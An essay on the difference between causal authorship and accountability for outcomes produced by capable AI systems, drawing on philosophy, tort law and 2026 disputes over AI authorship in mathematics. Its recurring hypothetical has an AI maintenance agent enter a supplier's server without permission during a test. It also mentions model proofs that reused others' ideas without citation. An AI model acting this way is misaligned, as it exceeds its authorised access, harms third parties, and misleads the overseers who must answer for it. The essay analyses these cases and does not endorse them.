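# Separating causal credit from accountability for what capable AI systems do

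## Producing an outcome and answering for it

Being responsible for an outcome can mean having produced it or having to answer for it. In most human affairs the same person does both, so the difference hardly matters. It matters with capable AI systems because a system that works for hours toward a goal may find a proof, or break into a computer, by a route that nobody chose for it. The question of who produced the result is then separate from the question of who owes an explanation or compensation. Philosophers and lawyers developed distinctions of this kind for human beings, and how far they apply to machines is disputed.

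In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an AI agent trained by another company to maintain its software. (In AI, an agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal, while philosophers use the word for anything that acts.) In one week, the AI agent finds a repair that no engineer had found and, while testing the repair, enters a supplier's server without permission. An engineer had approved its plan, which included a test but did not specify which machines the test would involve.

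The candidates for taking credit for the repair and answering for the intrusion are the same: the AI agent, the engineer assigned to check what it does (the overseer), the firm that put it to work (the deployer) and the company that trained the model (the developer). A firm that took credit for the repair but blamed the agent for the intrusion would look shifty, though it isn't obvious that the firm would be wrong.

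### Four senses of one word

Part of the trouble is that "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014), a chapter in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, explains each one. The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because his post carries that duty (role-responsibility). He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it (causal responsibility). Some people think he is insane, but his doctors consider him responsible for his actions, meaning he can understand reasons and act on them (capacity-responsibility). The courts find him responsible for the deaths and lost property, and he is also morally to blame (legal and moral liability-responsibility).

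The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. He may have been wrong about the facts, but he used the word correctly, since storms, animals and conditions can all be responsible in the causal sense. Boxer also reports Hart's observation that saying a living person *was* responsible for something is about causes, while saying she *is* responsible for it is about liability. So the supplier can accept that the AI agent was causally responsible for the intrusion without knowing who is liable for it.

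A causal contribution is the part that a person, system or event played in bringing about an outcome, whether or not that part deserves praise or blame. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest plainly caused the breakage, but a host who angrily asks who is responsible wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who will pay.

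Causal contributions are also easy to make. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI systems and counts an actor as causally responsible if it was *a* cause, however minor. It suggests testing whether the actor's part was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The AI agent, the engineer, the firm and the developer all pass this test for both the repair and the intrusion. The supplier arguably passes too, if it left its server poorly secured.

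Credit for a discovery goes to its author. The author of an outcome is the party whose own choices or problem-solving chiefly explain it. In the causal sense, the AI agent is the author of the repair because its search explains why the repair turned up this week, when the engineers' efforts had not produced it. An outcome can also belong to its author in the stronger, moral sense that Gary Watson called attributability, and Porter and colleagues use the word "author" only in that sense. Much confusion about AI authorship comes from conflating the two senses, because a party can be the causal author of an outcome without having any values for the outcome to express.

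### Two questions about causes in law

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, involves two questions about causation. One concerns factual cause, which is something without which the harm would not have happened. The usual test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is the counterfactual question of whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action.

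A proximate cause is a factual cause linked closely enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "closely enough" has no precise definition, only a set of related formulas about directness, foreseeability and coincidence. The Third Restatement, an American summary of tort law, gives a sharper rule, which Garmisa (2021) quotes: liability extends only to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

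The Restatement prefers the term "scope of liability" to "proximate cause". According to H2O, an open legal casebook, "proximate cause" is misleading because the real issue is whether the defendant should bear responsibility for the harm. A proximate cause need not be the nearest one in space or time. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court said the proximate cause requirement prevents liability for results so loosely tied to the conduct that they look like chance.

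In the maintenance case, the engineer's approval is a factual cause of the intrusion, assuming that there would have been no test without it. Whether it is also a proximate cause depends on what, if anything, was careless about it. If she was careless in letting the AI agent run tests on machines that nobody had listed, the intrusion is the sort of harm that her carelessness risked. If her only lapse was to overlook that the repair would slow down the firm's billing, the intrusion falls outside the risk, and under the Restatement's rule she isn't liable for it, even though it would not have happened without her. Other doctrines could change the result again. The AI agent's act might count as a superseding cause, which is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Or the firm might face vicarious liability, which is liability without fault for a wrong done by another,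 as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

Moral philosophy has a rough counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Carolina Sartorio's principle that responsibility for an outcome derives from responsibility for something that caused it, provided that the person knew, or could and should have known, what was likely to follow. The engineer's moral responsibility, like her legal responsibility, depends largely on what she could have foreseen about the system she was checking.

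### Watson's two faces

Hart's category of moral liability still combines two things that Watson distinguished in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, who had objected to theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their own values. She argued that a person's values might be the product of a traumatic childhood, in which case tracing an act to them would establish only a superficial kind of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson agreed with Wolf that responsibility involves more than tracing acts to values, but denied that the tracing is superficial.

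An agent is responsible for an act in the attributability sense when the act expresses what the agent values or is committed to. This opens the agent to what Watson called aretaic appraisal, as when people call someone generous, cowardly or cruel. Accountability is being open to demands, sanctions or duties of repair for an outcome. In Watson's own account of accountability, people demand certain conduct of one another and respond adversely when they don't get it. Those responses can hurt, so it matters whether they are fair, and in particular whether the person had a reasonable chance of doing better. Merely recognising that an act was cruel doesn't raise this question of fairness.

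Watson's central case, as Tognazzini retells it, is a vicious criminal who was abused as a child. Unlike an injury caused by an animal, his crimes express what he stands for, so they are attributable to him. But his accountability is in doubt. Many people hesitate to blame him because he has already suffered a great deal and they suspect that such a childhood would have ruined them too.

The same distinction holds in a case that involves no excuse. Luvisotto, in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, takes from Watson the example of a friend who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier and more rewarding one. One may think her choice cowardly, and the cowardice is hers, but she isn't accountable for it, because accountability is always to somebody and she owes nobody an apology. Luvisotto adds that Watson meant the two labels to mark two kinds of responsibility,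 and that later writers used them for rival theories of a single kind.

*Worthy of Praise* argues that praiseworthiness is not the positive counterpart of blameworthiness in the accountability sense, and that explaining it requires attributability. If so, the firm's two questions are less alike than they looked. Giving credit for the repair means asking whose qualities it displays, while the supplier's complaint is about demands and redress. The firm could answer either question without answering the other.

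### Shoemaker's third kind

David Shoemaker thought that two kinds of responsibility were too few. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he added answerability, which is being open to a fair demand to give one's reasons for an act. The source for his cases here is Angela Smith, who disputes them in a 2012 reply with the same main title.

In one of Shoemaker's cases, the mother of a serial killer cannot stop caring about her son, though she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it shows who she is. But it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, since on Shoemaker's account it doesn't rest on reasons. He separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George misses all of Martha's hints and gives her her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is disappointed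 and gives up hoping. In the second, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker considers George merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs, which violate a basic demand of the marriage and call for sanctions.

Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She suggests that the mother does have reasons, which come from her shared history with the child. A woman who gave the child up at birth would presumably not feel the same. Smith concedes that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement over such cases. Her objection to the George and Martha stories is stronger. If Martha lost her temper over the flowers, George would still be the same man doing the same thing, so Martha's reaction can't be what makes him accountable rather than answerable. On Smith's account, George is answerable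 for both the flowers and the affairs, and the affairs are simply a more serious failure.

Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, is less exposed to that objection because it ties each kind of responsibility to a feature of the person who acts. According to Talbert's (2016) review, attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. A psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty and yet not be accountable, since the relevant anger is a demand that he appreciate what he did to his victim, which he can't do. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities may be accountable without being answerable, because it would be unfitting to criticise their poor moral judgement but fair to expect them to feel what they have done. Someone who slights a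 friend on a whim can be accountable for an act that reveals nothing about her character. Talbert doubts that blame always seeks this kind of acknowledgement, since people stay angry with the dead. Even so, these cases separate the kinds in more than one way, which makes them better evidence for real differences than Watson's two cases, which show only attributability without accountability.

### From one agent to several parties

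All these cases concern a single agent. Watson asks whether others may fairly blame the man for cruelty that was his own. If they may not, it does not follow that somebody else must answer for his crimes. His abusers may be to blame for the abuse, but that is a different wrong. The proposal about AI goes further by assigning authorship to a model and accountability to a person or a company. Watson and Shoemaker show at most that an author need not be accountable, not that accountability can move to another party. The proposal therefore needs a separate argument for holding the engineer or the firm accountable in the model's place.

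Hart's role-responsibility may offer a basis for accountability. Porter and colleagues divide Hart's senses of responsibility among different parties: an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but only people and institutions can have duties or bear moral and legal responsibility. They assume this on the ground that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. The engineer has a duty to check the plan no matter who carries it out, and Tognazzini points out that neglecting a role's duties can make a person responsible in the other senses too. But this makes her answerable only for her own neglect. If she checked the plan with proper care and the intrusion happened anyway, holding her or the firm accountable requires a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

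Smith's account, on which answerability is the whole of moral responsibility, also challenges the proposal. If Smith is right, a model that was the author of the intrusion in the strong sense would already be open to a demand for its reasons, and humans could not simply answer in its place. A defender of the split could claim only causal authorship, which does not imply answerability, but that is a much weaker claim about what the model did.

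On the first of the three main views, humans hold both the credit and the responsibility for the repair and the intrusion. On the separation view, a model can be the author of an outcome, causally or even in the sense of attributability, while humans are accountable for it. On the third view, the author of an outcome must answer for it. If the AI agent authored the intrusion, even if only causally, and cannot answer for it, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that it seems someone should be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions.

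## The view that humans hold both the credit and the responsibility

On the first view, the AI agent in the maintenance case is equipment. The firm's engineers repaired the software with its help, much as they might have used a good debugger, and the firm is responsible for the intrusion as it would be for any other accident with its tools. People who hold this view can accept that the model made a causal contribution, even the largest one, but they deny that this makes it an author in any sense that earns credit.

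The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave a well-known defence of this view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people design, make and own robots and decide what they do, either directly or by specifying how they learn, and that treating a robot as a person draws responsibility away from those people. The philosopher Deborah Johnson came to a similar conclusion in *Computer Systems* (2006). She didn't think computers were neutral, since people build each one to do certain things, but she argued that a system has no intentions of its own and gets its purpose from its designers and users. On her account, designer, system and user all play a part whenever a computer acts, so naming only the system leaves out the people involved.

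Neither argument depends on the system being weak. However capable the AI agent is, somebody decided that it could reach machines outside the firm. The sentence "the agent broke into the server" is true but leaves out that decision. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* summarises a letter in which Oxford researchers made the same point about scholarly writing. They argued that language models cannot bear accountability for choices that developers and then users made.

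In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, the mathematician Michael Harris (2026) uses the Bhopal disaster as an example. After a Union Carbide tank leaked poisonous gas near the Indian city, courts spent decades considering who was responsible for the deaths and injuries, and nobody suggested that the tank was at fault. Harris complains that even mathematicians who share his worries talk about AI as if it were a force of nature, when it is the product of decisions by a few very rich people.

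The tank is a good comparison for the intrusion but a poor one for the repair. The tank did not look for a way to leak, whereas when a model finds a proof, its search is a large part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) gives an example. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who is not a mathematician, asked the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of a certain function that matter for the prime numbers lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Sumner mostly sent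 messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

Anthropic's choices explain why there was a model that could do this, and Sumner's explain why it was working on the problem. Neither explains the decisive step of combining a paper Bombieri published in 2000 with a recent series by four other mathematicians. The people who trained the model may also have contributed little to the mathematics. Harris quotes Tony Feng, who has worked extensively with leading models, as saying that training them "did not involve imparting any of my own expertise".

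A defender can reply that humans supplied nearly all the proof's ingredients. This is true, but it supports crediting Bombieri and the other four, not Anthropic or Sumner. And if a person had combined the same papers, that person would have been the author of the result. So the argument from human choices is much stronger for responsibility than for credit, because it identifies people who could have prevented a harm but doesn't show that any of them found the proof.

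### What publishers require of an author

Another argument comes from research publishing and doesn't depend on what a model is. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) quotes COPE's position that AI tools can't be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". COPE adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences.

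The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, has a more detailed policy, which Harris quotes in *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026). Everyone whom a paper lists as an author must meet three conditions:

- They are an identifiable human being. Pen names are allowed if the ACM has contact details, but anonymous and collective authorship are not.
- They made substantial intellectual contributions to the work, for instance to its conception, design and analysis, and took part in drafting or revising it.
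- They take full responsibility for everything in the paper.

These rules have a practical purpose because a reader may find a mistake years after publication, and somebody then has to correct or defend the paper. Caparelli Piochi notes in *Credit Where Credit Is Due* that an AI system can't testify in a research misconduct inquiry, face professional sanctions for fabrication, or respond to critics. In Hart's terms, a byline gives its holders a role with duties attached. Those duties matter more as papers become easier to write. In Universiteit Leiden's (2026) account of the mathematicians' declaration, Leslie Ann Goldberg, the head of computer science at Oxford, warns that inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce and that new results then build on their errors.

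The ACM's policy treats contribution and responsibility as separate conditions for authorship, so a model that fails the responsibility condition may still meet the one for contribution. Some papers may also have no eligible author. If a model produced all the ideas in a proof and a person only checked it, the person can take responsibility but may not have contributed enough to be listed as an author.

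### The dispute in mathematics

In 2026 mathematicians and physicists had to apply these rules to real papers. In February four physicists posted a paper for which they had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that the physicists listed an OpenAI employee, Kevin Weil, as a co-author "on behalf of" the model.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The technical paper listed a single author, "OpenAI". A post on the blog that Fortnow writes for named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out "people at the end of the funnel". Fortnow agreed and compared the byline to "ATLAS Collaboration",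 the name under which almost three thousand physicists published work on the Higgs boson. But those physicists are also named at the end of their paper, and Fortnow thought OpenAI should do the same if it published its own, with at least one person to handle legal matters.

Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the conjecture, and a reader commented under Fortnow's post that "Claude" was now also an author. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that by November OpenAI was signing papers as a company, while Anthropic listed Claude as the author. Even at Anthropic, people describe the work in different ways. When the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, he presented it as something he had done "working with Claude", according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel,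 2026).

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June 2026, is the clearest statement of the opposite position. It followed a workshop in Leiden the previous September, where about 60 people discussed how automation would affect mathematics. A smaller group spent eight months on the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that he had never seen so much debate over such a short document. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration and, according to the declaration's *News* page, so did the journal Nature. By the end of July, more than 3,300 people had signed it.

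The drafters say that mathematical results have had specific authors, who "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness", and that the field's standards of merit rest on this. They therefore recommend that responsibility for a paper's correctness, and for its citations, stay exclusively with its human authors. They also recommend that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", because AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

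The recommendation about authorship is partly aimed at companies. The drafters worry that models return other people's ideas without citing them, and that press releases overstate what the tools did and understate the human work that made it possible. Critics raised a similar concern when students at Caltech planned a contest in which teams would use AI on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the critics gathered several thousand signatures for an open letter because they feared that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads".

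OpenAI answered the Declaration on 1 August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, at a cost of roughly $2,000 in computing. The company expressed respect for the signatories but disagreed with them, arguing that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by a model would misrepresent both the model's part and the nature of human intellectual work. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. OpenAI thus applied the separation view, crediting the model with generating the proofs while taking responsibility for their correctness itself.

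In *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris quotes an unnamed drafter of the Declaration who called it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that sells a model gains when the model gets the credit, but the company's description of the work could still be true.

Other researchers have found a compromise. Scientific American describes two quantum cryptography preprints, submitted on the same day, that prove the same result. Humans signed both papers and credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, another OpenAI model, with the core ideas. This satisfies the publishers but only half of what the Leiden drafters asked for, because humans hold the responsibility while an automated system gets some of the credit.

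### Gowers's autonomous mathematician and Fortnow's student

The mathematician Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but didn't sign the Declaration. His doubts are mainly about authorship. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI that reads the literature by itself, picks out problems and solves many of them. It also writes its solutions in a form that a computer can check, so nobody seriously doubts that they are correct. He argues that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. He then supposes that another model could explain each proof as fully as anyone wanted, and asks why mathematicians should resist such a future.

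Gowers thinks the unit-distance result is already close to this. People explained the proof very well, and the model drew on difficult human mathematics, but the solution itself has not been credited to a human, "and nor should it be in my view". Harris says that Thomas Hales, another prominent mathematician, declined to sign for the same reason.

Gowers would also change what earns credit. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works through the solution and explains it to others, he would give most of the credit to the second. This credit would be closer to the gratitude people feel toward the writer of a beautiful textbook than to admiration for talent. Theorems might end up without owners, as most stars have no names. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, goes further and suggests that faster progress may require accepting the loss of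 human credit.

In Fortnow's thought experiment, a professor writes a paper with a student by email, and the two put in equal effort. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow thinks the student's name should be removed from the paper, but that it would feel strange for the professor to publish it alone.

The case is hard to reconcile with the view that humans hold all the credit. Half of the ideas did not come from the professor. The student has no claim to them, and the professor didn't know that a model was involved, so it is hard to say that the professor had those ideas by using a tool. It seems more accurate to say that no human deserves credit for them. One commenter on Fortnow's post proposed that the author is whoever wrote the prompt, as with a paper based on a computer simulation. Another pointed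 out that, according to the paper, an AI had also generated the prompt.

Fortnow stays fairly close to the tool view. He thinks a model is a tool once a company releases it, and an outside researcher who uses it to solve a problem, even with one prompt, need only disclose its role. If somebody builds an AI mathematician that needs no prompts, he considers the builder the author. These answers keep a human on every paper, but they are hard to reconcile. The developer is an author while the model is private but not after it is released, even though the developer contributes the same thing to the proof in both cases. The answers make more sense as decisions about who is best placed to answer for a paper.

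A different version of the tool view avoids the problem with the student. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, also holds that AI is a tool, but he concludes that evaluators should subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could have done, even where a person did it by hand. The person gets credit for what only a human could supply, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or assuming responsibility. The professor would then get credit for their own half, minus whatever a model could have reproduced. Guo's version is more accurate about who did what, but it gives up the claim that all the credit is human, because some of the credit now belongs to nobody.

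### How defenders reply

In reply to Gowers, Harris proposes that only something that intends to be an author can be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. Harris also asks whether Gowers's autonomous AI would have intentions and, if so, why it would intend to be a mathematician and not a ballet dancer.

The blocks example is weaker support than Harris needs, because we can explain why the blocks aren't the author without mentioning intention. They did not solve a problem, and if they fell again they would spell nonsense. Claude's work on the zeta function involved trying ideas, discarding them and checking the ones that survived, and the resulting proof was no coincidence. Intention may still be necessary for authorship in the sense of attributability, but it isn't obviously needed for causal authorship.

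The better of Harris's two answers is that authorship is a social convention, and that communities have always set its terms to suit themselves. He draws on the historian Peter Galison's study of particle physics, where experiments grew too large for anyone to say whose they were. One collaboration at Stanford decided in 1988 that every physicist would be an author of every physics paper, and that the engineers would be authors of the first. Another, at Fermilab near Chicago, required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Neither rule follows from the meaning of the word "author". Harris sees reserving authorship for humans as a political proposal of the same kind, and he expects the matter to be decided politically.

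Defenders can also answer Gowers's claim that a checked proof leaves nothing to be responsible for by citing OpenAI's ten results. The proofs came with computer-checkable certificates, but according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians found within days that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without proper citation. The result about packing balls in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and the one about groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Miller spoke of research misconduct, and OpenAI had to change the wording of its announcement, which had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

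A computer can check that a proof is valid, but a valid proof can still contain someone else's idea presented as new, and somebody has to answer for that. When OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported a dispute about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Gowers expects such disputes to fade, because models may get better at revealing their sources and people may stop caring who owns a theorem. He may be right about the long run, but as long as jobs and prizes depend on credit, humans would still be accountable for a lot even with his autonomous mathematician.

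### A claim about the work or a rule about answering

The argument that a model cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility depends on the premise that only someone who can take responsibility for a work can be its author. If "author" is meant causally, that premise is false. A mathematician who dies the day after finishing a proof can't respond to critics or face sanctions, but she still found the proof. The ACM recognises this by allowing someone who met its conditions for authorship and then died before publication to stay on the paper, with the permission of the estate or next of kin.

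The stronger, moral sense of authorship doesn't support the premise either. Watson's example of the abused criminal shows that an act can belong to someone whose accountability is in doubt. On Smith's account, an author must at least be answerable, but the abilities that COPE and Caparelli Piochi mention, such as signing contracts and facing sanctions, mostly concern accountability. A model can give reasons for the steps of a proof when asked, whether or not those reasons led to the steps.

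If "author" means a person whom a journal lists, the premise is true because journals have made it so. Some defenders openly use the word this way. Denmark's culture minister told an entrepreneur who had used AI on his autobiography that he hadn't written it himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text and was never its sole origin. That definition is workable, but under it the entrepreneur could be the author of a book in which a model wrote every sentence. Readers could learn from his name on the cover whom to complain to, but not who had the ideas.

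The publishers' position is best understood as a rule that keeps someone answerable, and it should be judged by whether it works. Caparelli Piochi supports the ban on AI authors but warns that a ban alone encourages researchers to hide what a model did so they can claim all the credit. He cites an estimate that authors used AI in 9–16% of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. He proposes keeping human authors and requiring an account of what the AI contributed, one of several schemes that record contributions separately from responsibility.

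He also narrows what the human authors must answer for. Since they may never understand how a model reached its result, he would hold them responsible for the checks they designed and carried out, for being honest about the limits of those checks, and for the decision to publish. He compares the model to a telescope, whose builders win the prizes for what it detects. The comparison supports holding the humans responsible better than it supports giving them the credit, because the telescope's builders decided how it would observe, while Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude.

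Two readers of *Quick clarification on authorship* disagreed about whether the rule needs human credit. One argued that whoever takes credit for a paper's strengths should also take the blame for its faults, and that holding software accountable is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. The other would let an AI be a co-author, since the ACM's rules already make the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. The second reader has the stronger argument about credit, because adding the model's name doesn't reduce the responsibility of a person who is fully responsible for the whole paper.

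A paper with no human name on it is harder to defend. OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for its results and would update the paper. But Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician who had examined the work on groups, thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly. He blamed its "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. When the only name on a paper is a company's, an outsider can't easily tell which employees should answer a complaint. The ACM's insistence on identifiable people addresses this problem, and would do so just as well if the paper named the model as the source of the proof.

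## The view that a model can be the author while humans answer

A paper can name a model as the source of a proof and still name the people who answer for that proof. The separation view extends this arrangement to everything a model does. In the maintenance case, people who hold this view would say that the AI agent found the repair and also broke into the supplier's server. They would add that people or companies owe the supplier an explanation and compensation, and that the agent's authorship doesn't excuse any of them.

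The modest version of this view is only that a model can be the causal author of what it does. A more ambitious version adds attributability, so that "ingenious" or "reckless" could be literally true of the agent. The modest version is much easier to defend, and people who hold the view don't always say which version they mean.

### Sources of good and evil

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave an early defence of this view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that an artificial agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility, and called this "mind-less morality".

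Floridi and Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At that level, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents looking after a hospital patient, one of whom kills her while the other cures her. One is a human and the other a machine, but an observer who sees only the chosen features can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

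Floridi and Sanders think that identifying the source of an act is a different task from judging whether the source deserves praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus killed his father despite doing everything he could to avoid it. Both are sources of what happened, but neither is responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming a program would be ridiculous. People can re-engineer a program that does harm without punishing it, just as they can raise the banks of a river that floods.

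Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for an act when it is the act's source, and they keep "responsible" for praise and blame. This is almost the reverse of Watson's usage, so it can mislead anyone who has just read him. When Floridi and Sanders say that a program is accountable for some harm, they mean that the harm came from it, not that the victim can demand anything from it.

The test for being an agent is also easy to pass. A spam filter that learns its user's preferences counts as an agent to a user who can't see the code, but may not to a programmer who can see how each change follows from the input. The supplier, who sees only the traffic on its server, could call the maintenance system an agent while the developer denied it, and both would be right at their own level. Floridi and Sanders accept this dependence on the observer, but it is awkward when trying to establish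 who did what.

Their moral verdicts are also limited. An agent counts as good if its actions stay within a threshold that people have set, such as a maximum share of messages that a filter may misplace. By that standard the maintenance agent did something bad, but that doesn't show what it values. The argument therefore supports only the modest version of the separation view, and like Watson's cases it leaves open who must answer instead. For example, knowing that a rescue dog isn't to blame for a bite doesn't settle whether its handler must pay.

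### Duties without personhood

A group of legal scholars has proposed a fuller arrangement. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they work for, above all when they work for governments. O'Keefe (2025) describes a difficulty with this proposal in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so he argues that at present "AIs should follow the law" is as empty as "cows should follow the law".

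Their solution is a category they call the legal actor, which is something the law recognises as capable of actions of its own and imposes duties on. A court could then treat the entry into the supplier's server as the AI agent's act and ask whether the agent breached a duty not to enter without permission. The agent would not need to be able to own property or sue anyone.

A legal person usually has both rights and duties, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have one without the other. The law protects young children, comatose patients and even some rivers while imposing few or no duties on them. They see no reason why it couldn't impose duties without granting rights when an entity can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. They cite slavery as the historical example of duties without rights, but firmly reject it as a model. They also concede that once AI agents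 matter economically and socially, people may be strongly tempted to give them rights as well. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a more ordinary precedent in Spanish law, but questions whether the proposal is technically feasible.

Bryson would presumably object that all this treats a tool as a culprit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply with the example of a knife. People should blame the stabber for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They deny that this excuses the stabber. In their view, calling an AI agent an actor describes more accurately what its developers and users are doing, which is creating and directing a new kind of actor, and those people should have a duty to ensure that it follows the law.

 

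O'Keefe and colleagues' other argument is a stronger objection to the first view. If the firm had sent a human contractor who entered the server, the contractor would have breached his own duty. If an AI agent enters it instead, and neither the engineer nor the firm was careless, nobody has breached a duty. The firm would have removed a duty by changing who did the work, which O'Keefe and colleagues call manifestly unjust.

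Many legal duties depend on what someone intended or knew, and critics say that software has no mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may consist largely of a disposition to act in ways that further some end, and that developers arguably try to train such dispositions into their models. They add that lawmakers needn't settle the metaphysics and can adopt whichever way of imputing mental states best protects the public. This makes legal authorship partly a matter of policy, so a court could attribute the intrusion to the AI agent even if Watson would not.

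The agent has no money, so a finding that it broke the law would not compensate the supplier for its losses. Whether the firm must pay depends on its own duties or on a rule like vicarious liability, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider a useful complement to their proposal. They note that such rules are weak in government work, where immunity often protects officials and the state.

Whether humans must answer for an agent also can't depend entirely on whether it broke a rule. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some conduct is harmless when people do it but damaging at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. A model might also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In such cases, somebody would still have to answer for the result even though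 the agent had done its legal duty.

### Contributors and guarantors

Medical editors faced a similar problem with human authors. By the 1990s, many papers had long lists of specialised authors, and readers couldn't tell who had done what or who would answer for a mistake. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that journals list contributors instead of authors and state what each had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who vouch for the integrity of the whole work.

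The maintenance firm could likewise say that the AI agent contributed the search and the code, the engineer reviewed the plan, and the engineer or her manager is the guarantor of the repair. In the two quantum cryptography preprints, the human authors credited a model with the core ideas but, oddly, did not list it as an author. The scheme would remove this oddity by listing the model and the humans together, since Rennie and colleagues wanted to abolish the line between authors and people thanked in the acknowledgements.

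But the 1997 proposal ties credit to responsibility more closely than the separation view does. Its contributors accept both for their own part of the work, whereas a model could receive only the credit, so the guarantor would have to take responsibility for the model's part. That is manageable if the guarantor knows the work from having taken part in it, as Rennie and colleagues assumed by choosing guarantors from among the contributors. Someone whose only contribution was to ask for a proof would first have to learn enough to vouch for it.

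### Two tags on one repair

The programmers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have a rule of this kind. Anyone who submits a change adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The human who signs must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool, the model version, and any specialised analysis tools.

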